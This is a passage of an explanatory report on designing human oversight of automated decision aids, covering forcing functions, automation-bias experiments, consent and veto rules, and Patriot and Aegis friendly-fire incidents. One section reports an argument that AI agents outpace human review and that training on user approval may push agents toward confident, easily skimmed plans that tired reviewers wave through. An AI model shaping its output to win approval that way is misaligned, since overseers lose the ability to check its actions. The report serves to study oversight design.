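Zhang and Reicherts compared evidence and recommendations more closely, in a task where pilots had to divert to another airport. One version of the program recommended an airport. Another kept an updated table of the surrounding airports and highlighted possible limitations of each. Pilots were less likely to rely too heavily on the program when it showed the table than when it made a recommendation, and they took about as long to decide. They decided fastest when they had both, because the table had already given them what they needed to judge the recommendation. The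 summary has no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

In another of their experiments, participants chose investment funds. One program recommended funds, while the other asked for the person's own plan and gave feedback on it. Feedback led to slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, but participants found that the recommendations gave them more fresh ideas. They were evenly split over which program they preferred.

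### Why the results differ

The sepsis experiment, which appears to favour a direct recommendation, did not make the same comparison as the aviation studies, which give reasons to avoid one. All the physicians already had the evidence in the case description, and every kind of advice named particular treatments. No group received evidence organised by the program without also receiving advice, so the sepsis result does not count against Miller's proposal.

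The program's mistakes also differed in size. A physician could often correct a poor recommendation by changing only the vasopressor, but a pilot could not have moved the aircraft to the western side of the storms by making small changes to the program's eastern route.

The physicians could also see more easily that the advice was doubtful. One short description gave the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and recent treatment. The pilots had to open separate weather displays, and some studied the forecast when they needed the current weather. Time may have mattered too, since a pilot approaching a runway in icing can't spend 106 seconds considering one command.

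Another possible reason is how often the machine is wrong. Following the sepsis recommendation every time would have led to an optimal choice in only about a third of decisions, so physicians often had reason to doubt it. The operator of a program that is nearly always right gets little practice adjusting its plans.

No experiment has separated these explanations. They suggest that, for the grid, a single recommendation is safest when the program's typical mistake is small, such as lowering a power station's output by too few megawatts, and most dangerous when its estimate of the whole network's state is wrong.

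### Order, defaults, confidence figures and reasons

Neither the sepsis experiment nor the flight-planning experiment varied the order of a list. But an operator short of time may read only the first few plans, so a ranked list is partly a recommendation. If the order is arbitrary, designers should label it as arbitrary, because many people will assume the first plan is the best. Fixed positions, such as the northern plan always on the left, would help a practised operator find a plan quickly without implying that it is better.

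Preselecting a plan goes further, because the operator can then run it with one key without looking at the others. The San Antonio flight shows that a suggestion can become the default even when nobody has preselected it, because people return to it after finding a fault in the alternative. Preselection saves the grid operator perhaps two seconds out of ten minutes, which is too little to justify that risk.

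A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. About nine in ten of the plans that a program labels "90%" should work, and the control room can check this against its records. Some figures rest on very few cases. Suppose 12 of the 100 similar patients in the sepsis program received a certain treatment and three of those 12 died. The estimated death rate is 25%, but one more death would have made it 33%. A doctor who sees "3 of 12 patients" can better judge how much weight to give the figure than one who sees only "25%".

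Even an accurate confidence figure doesn't show how bad a failure would be. Suppose one switching plan works 95% of the time and cuts off 200,000 customers when it fails, while another works 90% of the time and cuts off 20,000. On average, the first plan cuts off 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 customers and the second cuts off 0.10 × 20,000 = 2,000. An operator who sees only the confidence figures will probably choose the first.

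The confidence figure also can't reflect a risk that the program leaves out. The flight-planning program treated the forecast as certain, so any confidence it calculated for the eastern route would have been too high. Showing what happens to each route if the storm moves 30 miles would have been more useful.

People do ask for reasons. In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians wanted a causal explanation of the advice, and ten wanted to know which features of the patient it was based on. But Koon notes that people often don't think carefully about a program's explanations, and that complex ones may lead them to accept too much or too little of its advice. A reason helps most if it names something the person can check in the time available. For example, a grid operator can check "Needs breaker 14, which technicians repaired this morning" on the breaker's status page, but has little to check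 in "Ranked first because it cuts off the fewest customers."

The best time to show advice is also a compromise. Zhang and Reicherts argue that early advice offers fresh ideas but can anchor a person's thinking, while late advice may come after the person has settled on a plan. They suggest offering it when the person has a rough idea of what to do but is still weighing it up. A designer can encourage people to form that rough idea by showing the situation before the options, without requiring a first judgment.

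### A screen for the grid operator

When the alarm sounds, the screen could show only the network: the overloaded line, the time left before it trips, the load on the neighbouring lines and any equipment whose status changed that day. Pressing one key would open the plans, so an operator who had already been following the network could see them at once.

The next view would compare the best plan of each kind in one table. The figures here are invented.

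| | Shift current north | Shift current south | Lower a power station's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers who lose supply | 0 | 2,300 | 0 |
| Hospital's supply | Stays on | Stays on | Stays on |
| Highest load on another line | 97% | 81% | 92% |
| The same if demand rises by 4% | 101% | 84% | 96% |
| Time to carry out | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Must be true | Breaker 14 works after this morning's repair | Nothing unconfirmed | Another station can make up the shortfall |

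The fourth row tests each plan against a change the program did not predict. If the load on each line rises in proportion to demand, the northern plan would overload a line (97 × 1.04 ≈ 101). This plan looks as good as lowering the output if the operator considers only the effect on customers. The last row lists what the operator should check before choosing.

With three plans, the whole choice takes 335 of the 600 seconds. The operator could use some of the remaining 265 seconds to adjust a plan, as the physicians did. Selecting the northern plan might bring up close variants, such as one that sends less current north and also slightly lowers the power station's output. The operator would have time to read five variants at 45 seconds each. A link below the table would open a list of reasons why the program discarded other plans, and a blank field would let the operator enter their own plan.

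The program could put a small mark beside the plan it ranks first. The evidence doesn't settle whether this would help, so the control room should test the screen in a simulator with and without the mark, using both small and large planted errors. In both versions, no plan would be selected when the table opens, and pressing Enter would do nothing until the operator chose a column.

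## Getting the person to judge before accepting

An operator can pick a column from even a clear table of plans without thinking about it. Designers have therefore tried changing what the operator has to do, for example by making them give their own answer first or wait. Psychologists call such a measure a cognitive forcing function. It interrupts a person at the moment of decision so that they reason about the case instead of following a habit. Doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in this way before anyone tried the idea on users of AI. Other measures, such as training and rest, are taken before the alarm.

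### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the usual starting point, reports an online experiment in which 199 people saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. They made both choices from lists of about ten items. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations. In a quarter of the cases, it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrate.

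In two designs, the suggestion appeared at once. The other three forced some engagement:

- participants gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind;
- participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button;
- participants waited 30 seconds for it, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

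| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong: followed it | 64% | 48% | not applicable |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All cases: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to judge before accepting the AI's answer more than tripled their share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Across all cases, it made no significant difference to how often people chose correctly.

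With forcing, people did much better on the quarter of cases with wrong advice but hardly better overall, so they must have done worse on the rest. These figures imply that when the advice was right, people chose correctly in about 72% of cases if it appeared immediately and about 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have led people to miss or reject some good advice, an effect that Buçinca and colleagues did not report separately.

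Forcing people to judge first loses more correct choices as the machine improves. If the same effects applied to a power-grid program that recommends a bad plan in 3% of alarms, then in 1,000 alarms forcing would add about six correct choices among the 30 with bad advice and lose about 49 among the other 970. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true on a power grid, but the designer has to compare the two harms.

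The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting. Participants found them more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. This fits an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, as described in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

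Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups gained about equally when only the choice of ingredient was scored, so the evidence of unequal benefit depends on the measure.

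### Answering first

When people record an answer before they see the machine's, their answer can't be a copy, and they can see any disagreement between the two. But the machine's advice still influences them afterward. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants gave their own estimate first, then moved, on average, about halfway to the AI's figure. They moved toward it whether that made their estimate better or worse.

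A person who commits to a wrong answer before seeing the machine's may then defend it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100% before they see a language model's answer. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or entrench the accountant's own mistake.

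In another arrangement, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and the person is never asked to revise. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger (2026) found that this beat the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. Berger's explanation is that people can't tell correct from incorrect advice well enough for the usual arrangement to work.

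An invented example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and people are right in 70%, all making their mistakes independently. The first person and the AI are both right in 560 cases and both wrong in 60. A second person decides the other 380, where they disagree, and gets 266 right. That makes 826 correct answers, against 800 for the AI alone, and the second person has to look at only 38% of the cases. But if the first person and the AI work from the same outdated network map, they will often make the same mistake, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence that the answer is right. They would also agree less often when choosing among twelve switching plans than on a yes-or-no question.

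### Waiting and asking for advice

Showing advice only when the person clicks a button lets people try the problem unaided and stops unwanted advice from irritating them. But people can click immediately and see the advice before thinking, as in the usual design, or never click because they are wrongly confident. In the meal experiment, the button worked about as well as the other forcing designs, but each person answered only a dozen or so questions with it, probably too few to form a habit of clicking immediately.

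An enforced delay gives a person time to form a hypothesis but doesn't ensure that they form one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested two ten-second delays. When participants rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10, a delay after the recommendation improved both their reliance on the AI and their accuracy. When they rated it below 5, a delay before the recommendation, with a message that the AI was "thinking", did not help much. Because the delays differed in both their position and the participants' level of trust, the experiment does not establish that a delay after the recommendation is better. It suggests using the delay for people who are about to agree too readily.

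A designer can also withhold part of the machine's reasoning so the person has to fill it in. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but complete ones did better, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes. Withholding information may have made the suggestions harder to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Forcing people to look at a plan will not help much if they have to redo the program's work to find its fault.

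### Later trials, including language models

A person who reviews a language model's work often has to judge a multi-step plan, as the grid operator does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, a language model had written a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, and their drafts repeated it.

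Before commenting on the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would follow if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the "what if" group most often, and the difference between these two was significant (p = 0.008). But no group differed significantly from the one with no prompt.

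This result is less certain because, in an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the assumptions group had lower odds of a correct answer than the group without a prompt. In that analysis people also did better on faulty plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures, so right and wrong answers may be swapped somewhere. Until someone clears that up, the experiment is better evidence about which prompt to choose than about whether to use one.

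Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although using both did not significantly reduce the acceptance of faulty work. Designers therefore can't rely on users' opinions to pick a prompt. In interviews with 12 other people, both prompts often led them to return to plan steps or source documents they had skipped. The prompts did not significantly increase overall reported workload.

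Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk that psychiatric patients will become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In a chatbot study described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, accuracy fell from about 46% without help to 31% with faulty advice, and people high in need for cognition were again better at resisting that advice.

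Reviews of this research also reach different conclusions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing as a measure with positive effects, while *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse and notes that some physicians grow tired of alerts. On this evidence, forcing can make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but an organization can't assume that a particular prompt does so without testing it on its own staff.

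### Written reasons and accountability

Requiring people to write down the reason for a choice should reveal when they don't have one. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that drafts medication instructions for patients. When automatic checks flag a draft as risky, a reviewer has to approve or reject it and link their reasons to specific requirements. The paper reports no user study, so the effect on reviewers' judgement is unknown.

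The investment experiment by Zhang and Reicherts comes closer to a test, since the program that led to slightly better portfolios first asked people to write down their plan and reasons. Some participants found that writing helped them think. They also seemed to feel more responsible for the result, while people given recommendations tended to blame the AI for bad results. But others struggled to put their thoughts into words, and some suggested entering trades directly and writing only the reasons.

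A reason written after choosing may only justify the choice, and people soon start filling a compulsory text box with "looks fine". It would be quicker and more useful for the grid operator to confirm the one condition the chosen plan depends on, such as the state of breaker 14, before the program runs the plan.

People who expect to defend a decision have a motive to check it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study of airline pilots found no significant effect of accountability imposed by the experimenters, perhaps because pilots already answer for every flight. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors,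 but they may simply have been more careful people.

Advice may also do harm by making people less willing to admit they don't know, even when they care more about the result. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice lowered the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points, and that higher stakes did not significantly change this. Having to explain oneself to a superior is different from facing higher stakes, so its effect may differ. Still, an operator who is unsure should have a chance to say so before the plans appear.

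### Meeting failures in training

Training happens before the decision, so it doesn't use up any of the time available for deciding. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on a simulated life-support task like those that Manzey and colleagues reviewed. Some saw the computer give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of them. The experiment was small, and it measured checking better than it measured the rare error that checking should prevent.

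Lessons about bias in general have a weaker record. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about commission errors, but debiasing training for medical diagnosis without AI has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer errors on written cases, and another study in which similar training did not help medical students. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial that found no difference in doctors' error rates with the tool, although doctors who were interviewed liked it.

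These results support training grid operators in simulator sessions where the program actually recommends bad plans. The bad plans should have several causes, such as an outdated map and a wrong demand forecast, since operators who have seen only one cause may look only for that one. The sessions should also include many sound plans, or operators may learn to reject whatever the program recommends.

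### Whether supervising wears people down

All these measures rely on the reviewer being able to judge the options once they try. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents erodes that ability. An agent is a program that carries out many steps by itself, and it produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than its user can review them. The user has to pursue their own goal, assess each step and foresee its consequences, all at the same time. When most requests are routine, people fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting a fluent summary. As the agent does more of the work, they also get less practice at the task and lose the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes.

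Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's older argument. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of what the systems do. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training may favour such plans, which then make careful review even less likely. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they treat approval as evidence that somebody examined the action.

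Some parts of the argument have more support than others. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people accept wrong advice during a session. A lasting loss of skill is harder to demonstrate, because researchers must test people without the machine after months of use. One of the few such results comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports, and they present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

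One reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, is that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to improve at it. A researcher could find out by assigning some reviewers to supervise agents all day and others to alternate with unaided work, then testing both groups without AI after six months.

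Others reply that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations are necessary, but note that using them requires the same attention and expertise that supervision may be weakening. They therefore propose six groups of remedies and advise combining them. They tested none of the remedies, but other researchers have tested a few.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
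| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | Answering first, advice on request, questions about assumptions | Tested, with mixed results |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what an agent may do alone, reviewing related actions together | Proposed |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Tracking review times, planted errors, audits of past decisions | Proposed as ways to detect decline |
| Training | Critical reading of AI output, recognising one's own fatigue, regular unaided work | Proposed in this form, though small trials support related training |
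| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation, shifts | Proposed |
| Roles | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approval, no targets for volume | Proposed |

Breaks and rotation don't depend on tired people noticing their own fatigue. Their main drawback is the staff time they take, including a handover at each change. The newcomer needs time to get oriented, so a control room should rotate people between alarms and allow for an overlap. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would provide both variety and practice. Grid operators could plan the switching for a recorded alarm by themselves every week, then compare their plan with the program's. Nobody has established how often they would need to do this to keep their skill.

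### Fitting the measure to the decision window

A forcing measure can use only the time left after the ordinary review. If a line will trip in 20 seconds and the program hides its plans for 30, the line trips ten seconds before the operator can see them. The operator can't even approve the first plan unread, though that plan would usually have been right. A program that imposes a pause should therefore calculate the spare time first and skip the pause when there is none.

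When an operator has only seconds to choose, the useful measures are failure training, unaided practice and sensible shifts, which all come before the choice. They won't give the operator time to compare plans, but they may help them recognise a bad plan of a familiar kind.

An operator with minutes to spare has time for a few short measures. The three-plan screen takes 335 of the operator's 600 seconds, and the operator spends the first two minutes studying the network. The program can hide the plans during those two minutes without adding any time. Just before opening them, the operator could press a key for "north", "south", "lower output" or "not sure", which might take five seconds. Confirming the condition that the chosen plan depends on might take another 20. With eight plans, the ordinary review takes 560 seconds. The remaining 40 would be enough for both steps but not for a written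 explanation that takes a minute.

When a choice can wait for days, there is time for the slower measures. Suppose engineers have two days to choose a switching plan for next month's maintenance. One engineer could spend an hour choosing a plan and writing down the reasons without seeing the program's choice. If the two choices differed, a second engineer could decide between them the next morning, rested and with no earlier answer of their own to defend.

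## Deciding what happens if nobody answers in time

Engineers planning next month's maintenance can ask for another day, but an overloaded power line trips after ten minutes whether or not the operator has chosen a plan. Any set of options with a deadline therefore has a default outcome if nobody answers, even if its designer never specified one. Here, if the program keeps waiting for an answer, the default is that the line trips.

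### Four rules for silence

A designer can choose among four rules: the familiar consent and veto rules, a safe holding action, and limits approved in advance. A safe holding action is a limited step the machine takes by itself to keep things from getting worse while a person decides. Under limits approved in advance, the machine can act alone in the conditions people have chosen and must ask in all others.

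| Rule | If the grid operator does not answer | What the operator has to do | How the rule fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | The line trips | Judge a plan and approve it before the deadline | A good plan comes too late, or the operator approves a bad one unread |
| Veto | The program runs its first plan | Notice a bad plan and stop it in time | A bad plan runs while the operator is busy |
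| Holding action | The program lowers one power station's output by an agreed amount | Choose a plan before the extra time runs out | The step does harm itself, or gains less time than expected |
| Limits approved in advance | The program runs any plan within the limits and leaves the rest | Set the limits months earlier, and know when the program is using them | Something happens that nobody foresaw when setting the limits |

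Researchers often call the first two rules management by consent and management by exception. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, accepted that high levels of automation often suit rigid tasks with little chance of failure. But she advised against them in time-critical work with many changing constraints, such as air traffic control, because no automated aid is perfectly reliable there. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she granted that less automation can mean more work for operators, but argued that it keeps them involved and aware of the situation. Her advice favours consent in the settings where a person is most likely to answer too late, so a designer has to weigh it against the harm done by missed deadlines.

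Under a veto rule, silence may mean that the operator agrees with the plan, is still reading it, has left the desk or has lost the connection. The machine acts in the same way in all four cases. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes three rules for an unmanned military vehicle that loses contact with its controllers:

- fail-safe: it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming;
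- fail-dangerous: it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself;
- fail-deadly: it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Under the third rule, a broken radio link counts as permission. A grid program with a veto rule would also go ahead with its plan if the link to the control room failed during the countdown. To prevent this, the designer could let the countdown run only while the operator's screen keeps confirming that it is displaying the plan and that the stop button works. Without that confirmation, the program would switch to the holding action.

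Holding actions can also give people too little time. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the reactor automatically stopped its chain reaction, but the core still produced heat and needed a steady flow of water. According to Scharre, the operators took eight minutes to discover that someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. Stopping the reaction was the right first step, but the operators needed more time than it gave them. On the grid, lowering one station's output relieves the overloaded line only as long as another station can make up the shortfall.

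A designer can combine the rules. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. It marks a zone around each friendly aircraft where it may not fire, a limit approved in advance, and a person must still approve each target. When he wrote, at least 30 countries had similar defences with a veto mode, for attacks with too many missiles for anyone to approve each shot.

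### Comparing the cost of mistakes with the cost of delay

A calculation shows when a consent rule does better than a veto rule. Suppose 2% of the program's plans are wrong, and running a wrong one causes a loss of 1,000. Under the veto rule, operators stop 20% of the wrong plans and the other 80% go ahead, so the expected loss per plan is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16.

Under the consent rule, nothing happens until the operator responds, so they look more closely and approve only half of the wrong plans. That reduces the loss from wrong plans to 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. But they also miss the deadline on 20% of the good plans, which make up 98% of all plans. If each missed good plan causes a loss of *c*, this adds 0.98 × 0.2 × *c* = 0.196*c*.

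| Cost of missing a good plan | Expected loss, consent rule | Expected loss, veto rule | Better rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12.0 | 16 | Consent |
| 30.6 | 16.0 | 16 | Neither |
| 50 | 19.8 | 16 | Veto |

The calculation leaves out good plans that operators mistakenly reject under either rule. If operators vetoed 5% of the good plans, losing 50 each time, the veto rule's expected loss would rise by about 2.5, to 18.5. That is still slightly lower than the loss calculated for the consent rule.

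The result depends heavily on how carefully people check before approving. If tired operators approve 80% of the wrong plans, the consent rule loses 16 on wrong plans alone, as much as the veto rule, and every missed deadline adds to that loss. An organisation that adopts a consent rule for safety therefore needs evidence that its staff reject bad plans.

A holding action makes the consent rule more attractive because it reduces the loss from a late answer. If the grid program lowers a station's output when the operator hasn't answered, a missed deadline might cause a loss of 10, including the loss from the holding action itself, instead of 50. The consent rule's expected loss then falls from about 20 to about 12.

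Average losses also don't show whether mistakes happen together. Scharre points out that identical machines are likely to share a flaw, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. If 20 control rooms used the same faulty program under a veto rule, a heatwave could lead all of them to run a wrong plan in the same hour. The resulting blackout might do far more than 20 times the damage of one wrong plan.

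### The Patriot shootings in 2003

The best-documented failures of both rules come from the Patriot, an air-defence system that the United States Army used in the invasion of Iraq. Its radar detects aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire at those classified as threats. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, which is a consent rule. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, which is a veto rule.

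Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when hitting the wrong object would be a minor concern. Patriot operated lower, in skies full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. At that rate, if the software mistook just one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about as many false detections as real ones.

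The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what went wrong. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second means of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area.

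The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. They shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real missile might have killed the crew during the same delay.

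According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so the consent rule did not prevent this shooting. Cummings writes that the operators in the 2003 shootings had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, citing an Army report from that year. Ten seconds may have been typical of the automatic mode. For the Tornado, the inquiry's figure of one minute is more reliable, because its investigators studied that shot and had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

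### A safeguard that fired a missile

After the first shooting, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they put the launchers on standby, which kept the system in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April a false missile track appeared, probably because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target that didn't exist, found an American F/A-18 nearby and killed its pilot.

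The United States Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, as did the command centre and a second battery. Their reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, and they point to different remedies. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard had turned an order to prepare into the final approval, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A designer should give each command the same effect in every mode, or at least display what will happen next, such as "Launchers will fire at once". If Central Command is right, three groups agreed without judging independently, so a second reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing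 the first reviewer's.

The reviews did not treat the shootings as simple mistakes by individuals. The American Forces Press Service article *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew that hit the Tornado had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because at least eight of the nine engagements succeeded. But it found that the identification system performed very poorly, air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control.

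According to Hawley, the Air Force's immediate response went further, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This consent rule required approval from someone elsewhere, and ballistic missiles often left too little time to ask for it. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out how many would have got through under the new rule.

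The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley judged in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially in situations the crews had not practised. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whichever mode it is in.

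### How the Navy uses Aegis

United States Navy warships have a comparable system called Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use their systems. Each system has one mode that requires a person to fire and another that fires automatically at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it.

Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions separately. One function sends identification requests to aircraft in a chosen area, another classifies them by features such as speed and course, and another, called Auto-Special, fires. A captain can therefore automate identification and keep the firing decision. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement.

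The Army and Navy also had different habits. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft even when the system could do so alone. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

However, a crew that makes every decision itself can still follow a dangerous default. The same manual required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct identification signal came back. That rule would have counted against the Tornado too, because its transponder was broken.

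The Navy's approach did not prevent the USS *Vincennes* disaster of 1988, in which the crew thought a climbing airliner was descending. Cummings partly blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. Crew members had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Under a consent rule, the screen needs to show the facts that approval depends on.

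More recently, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a drone and missile attack had come earlier than the crew expected, adding to their stress, and that many problems contributed, some of them systemic. The case confirms that Aegis crews still hit friendly aircraft, but without knowing which mode the ship was using, we can't treat it as evidence for or against a firing rule.

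These few incidents are too different to show which service has the safer policy. Patriot crews had very little time because they had to stop ballistic missiles, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats as the airliner approached. The incidents do show that either rule can fail, and that a mode's name is a poor guide to how people will use it.

### Gaining time with earlier warnings and reversible steps

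Often the best way to handle a deadline is to extend it. If the grid program forecasts an overload 30 minutes ahead instead of 10, the operator has 20 more minutes to choose. But earlier forecasts are usually less certain. If only two in five early warnings turn out to be real, the operator may stop taking them seriously.

Better information can have the same effect as an earlier warning. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had known more about the traffic around them. They would still have had a minute to decide, but could have spent less of it working out what was in the sky.

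Another way is to begin with steps a person can undo. Scharre recounts an American attack on a suspected radar site in Serbia on 17 April 1999. The crew launched a weapon they could steer using a camera in its nose. With 12 seconds left before impact, the picture became clearer, and the target looked like a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A later review of the recording showed a church and no identifiable radar.

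The crew could use those last seconds because they were watching the picture and had a safe place to send the weapon. A reversible step helps only if someone learns in time that it was wrong. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, but nobody aborted the one that hit the F/A-18. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not stopping it. Hawley disagreed because the board was judging with hindsight, and he doubted that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

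On the grid, the program could put the reversible steps of each plan first. Lowering a station's output slightly is easy to undo, while cutting off a factory may ruin a day's production even if power returns in a minute. The program could start the reversible steps under a veto rule and wait for consent before the others. When deciding which steps count as reversible, the designer should consider how long a mistake would take to notice.

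### Slowing the machine

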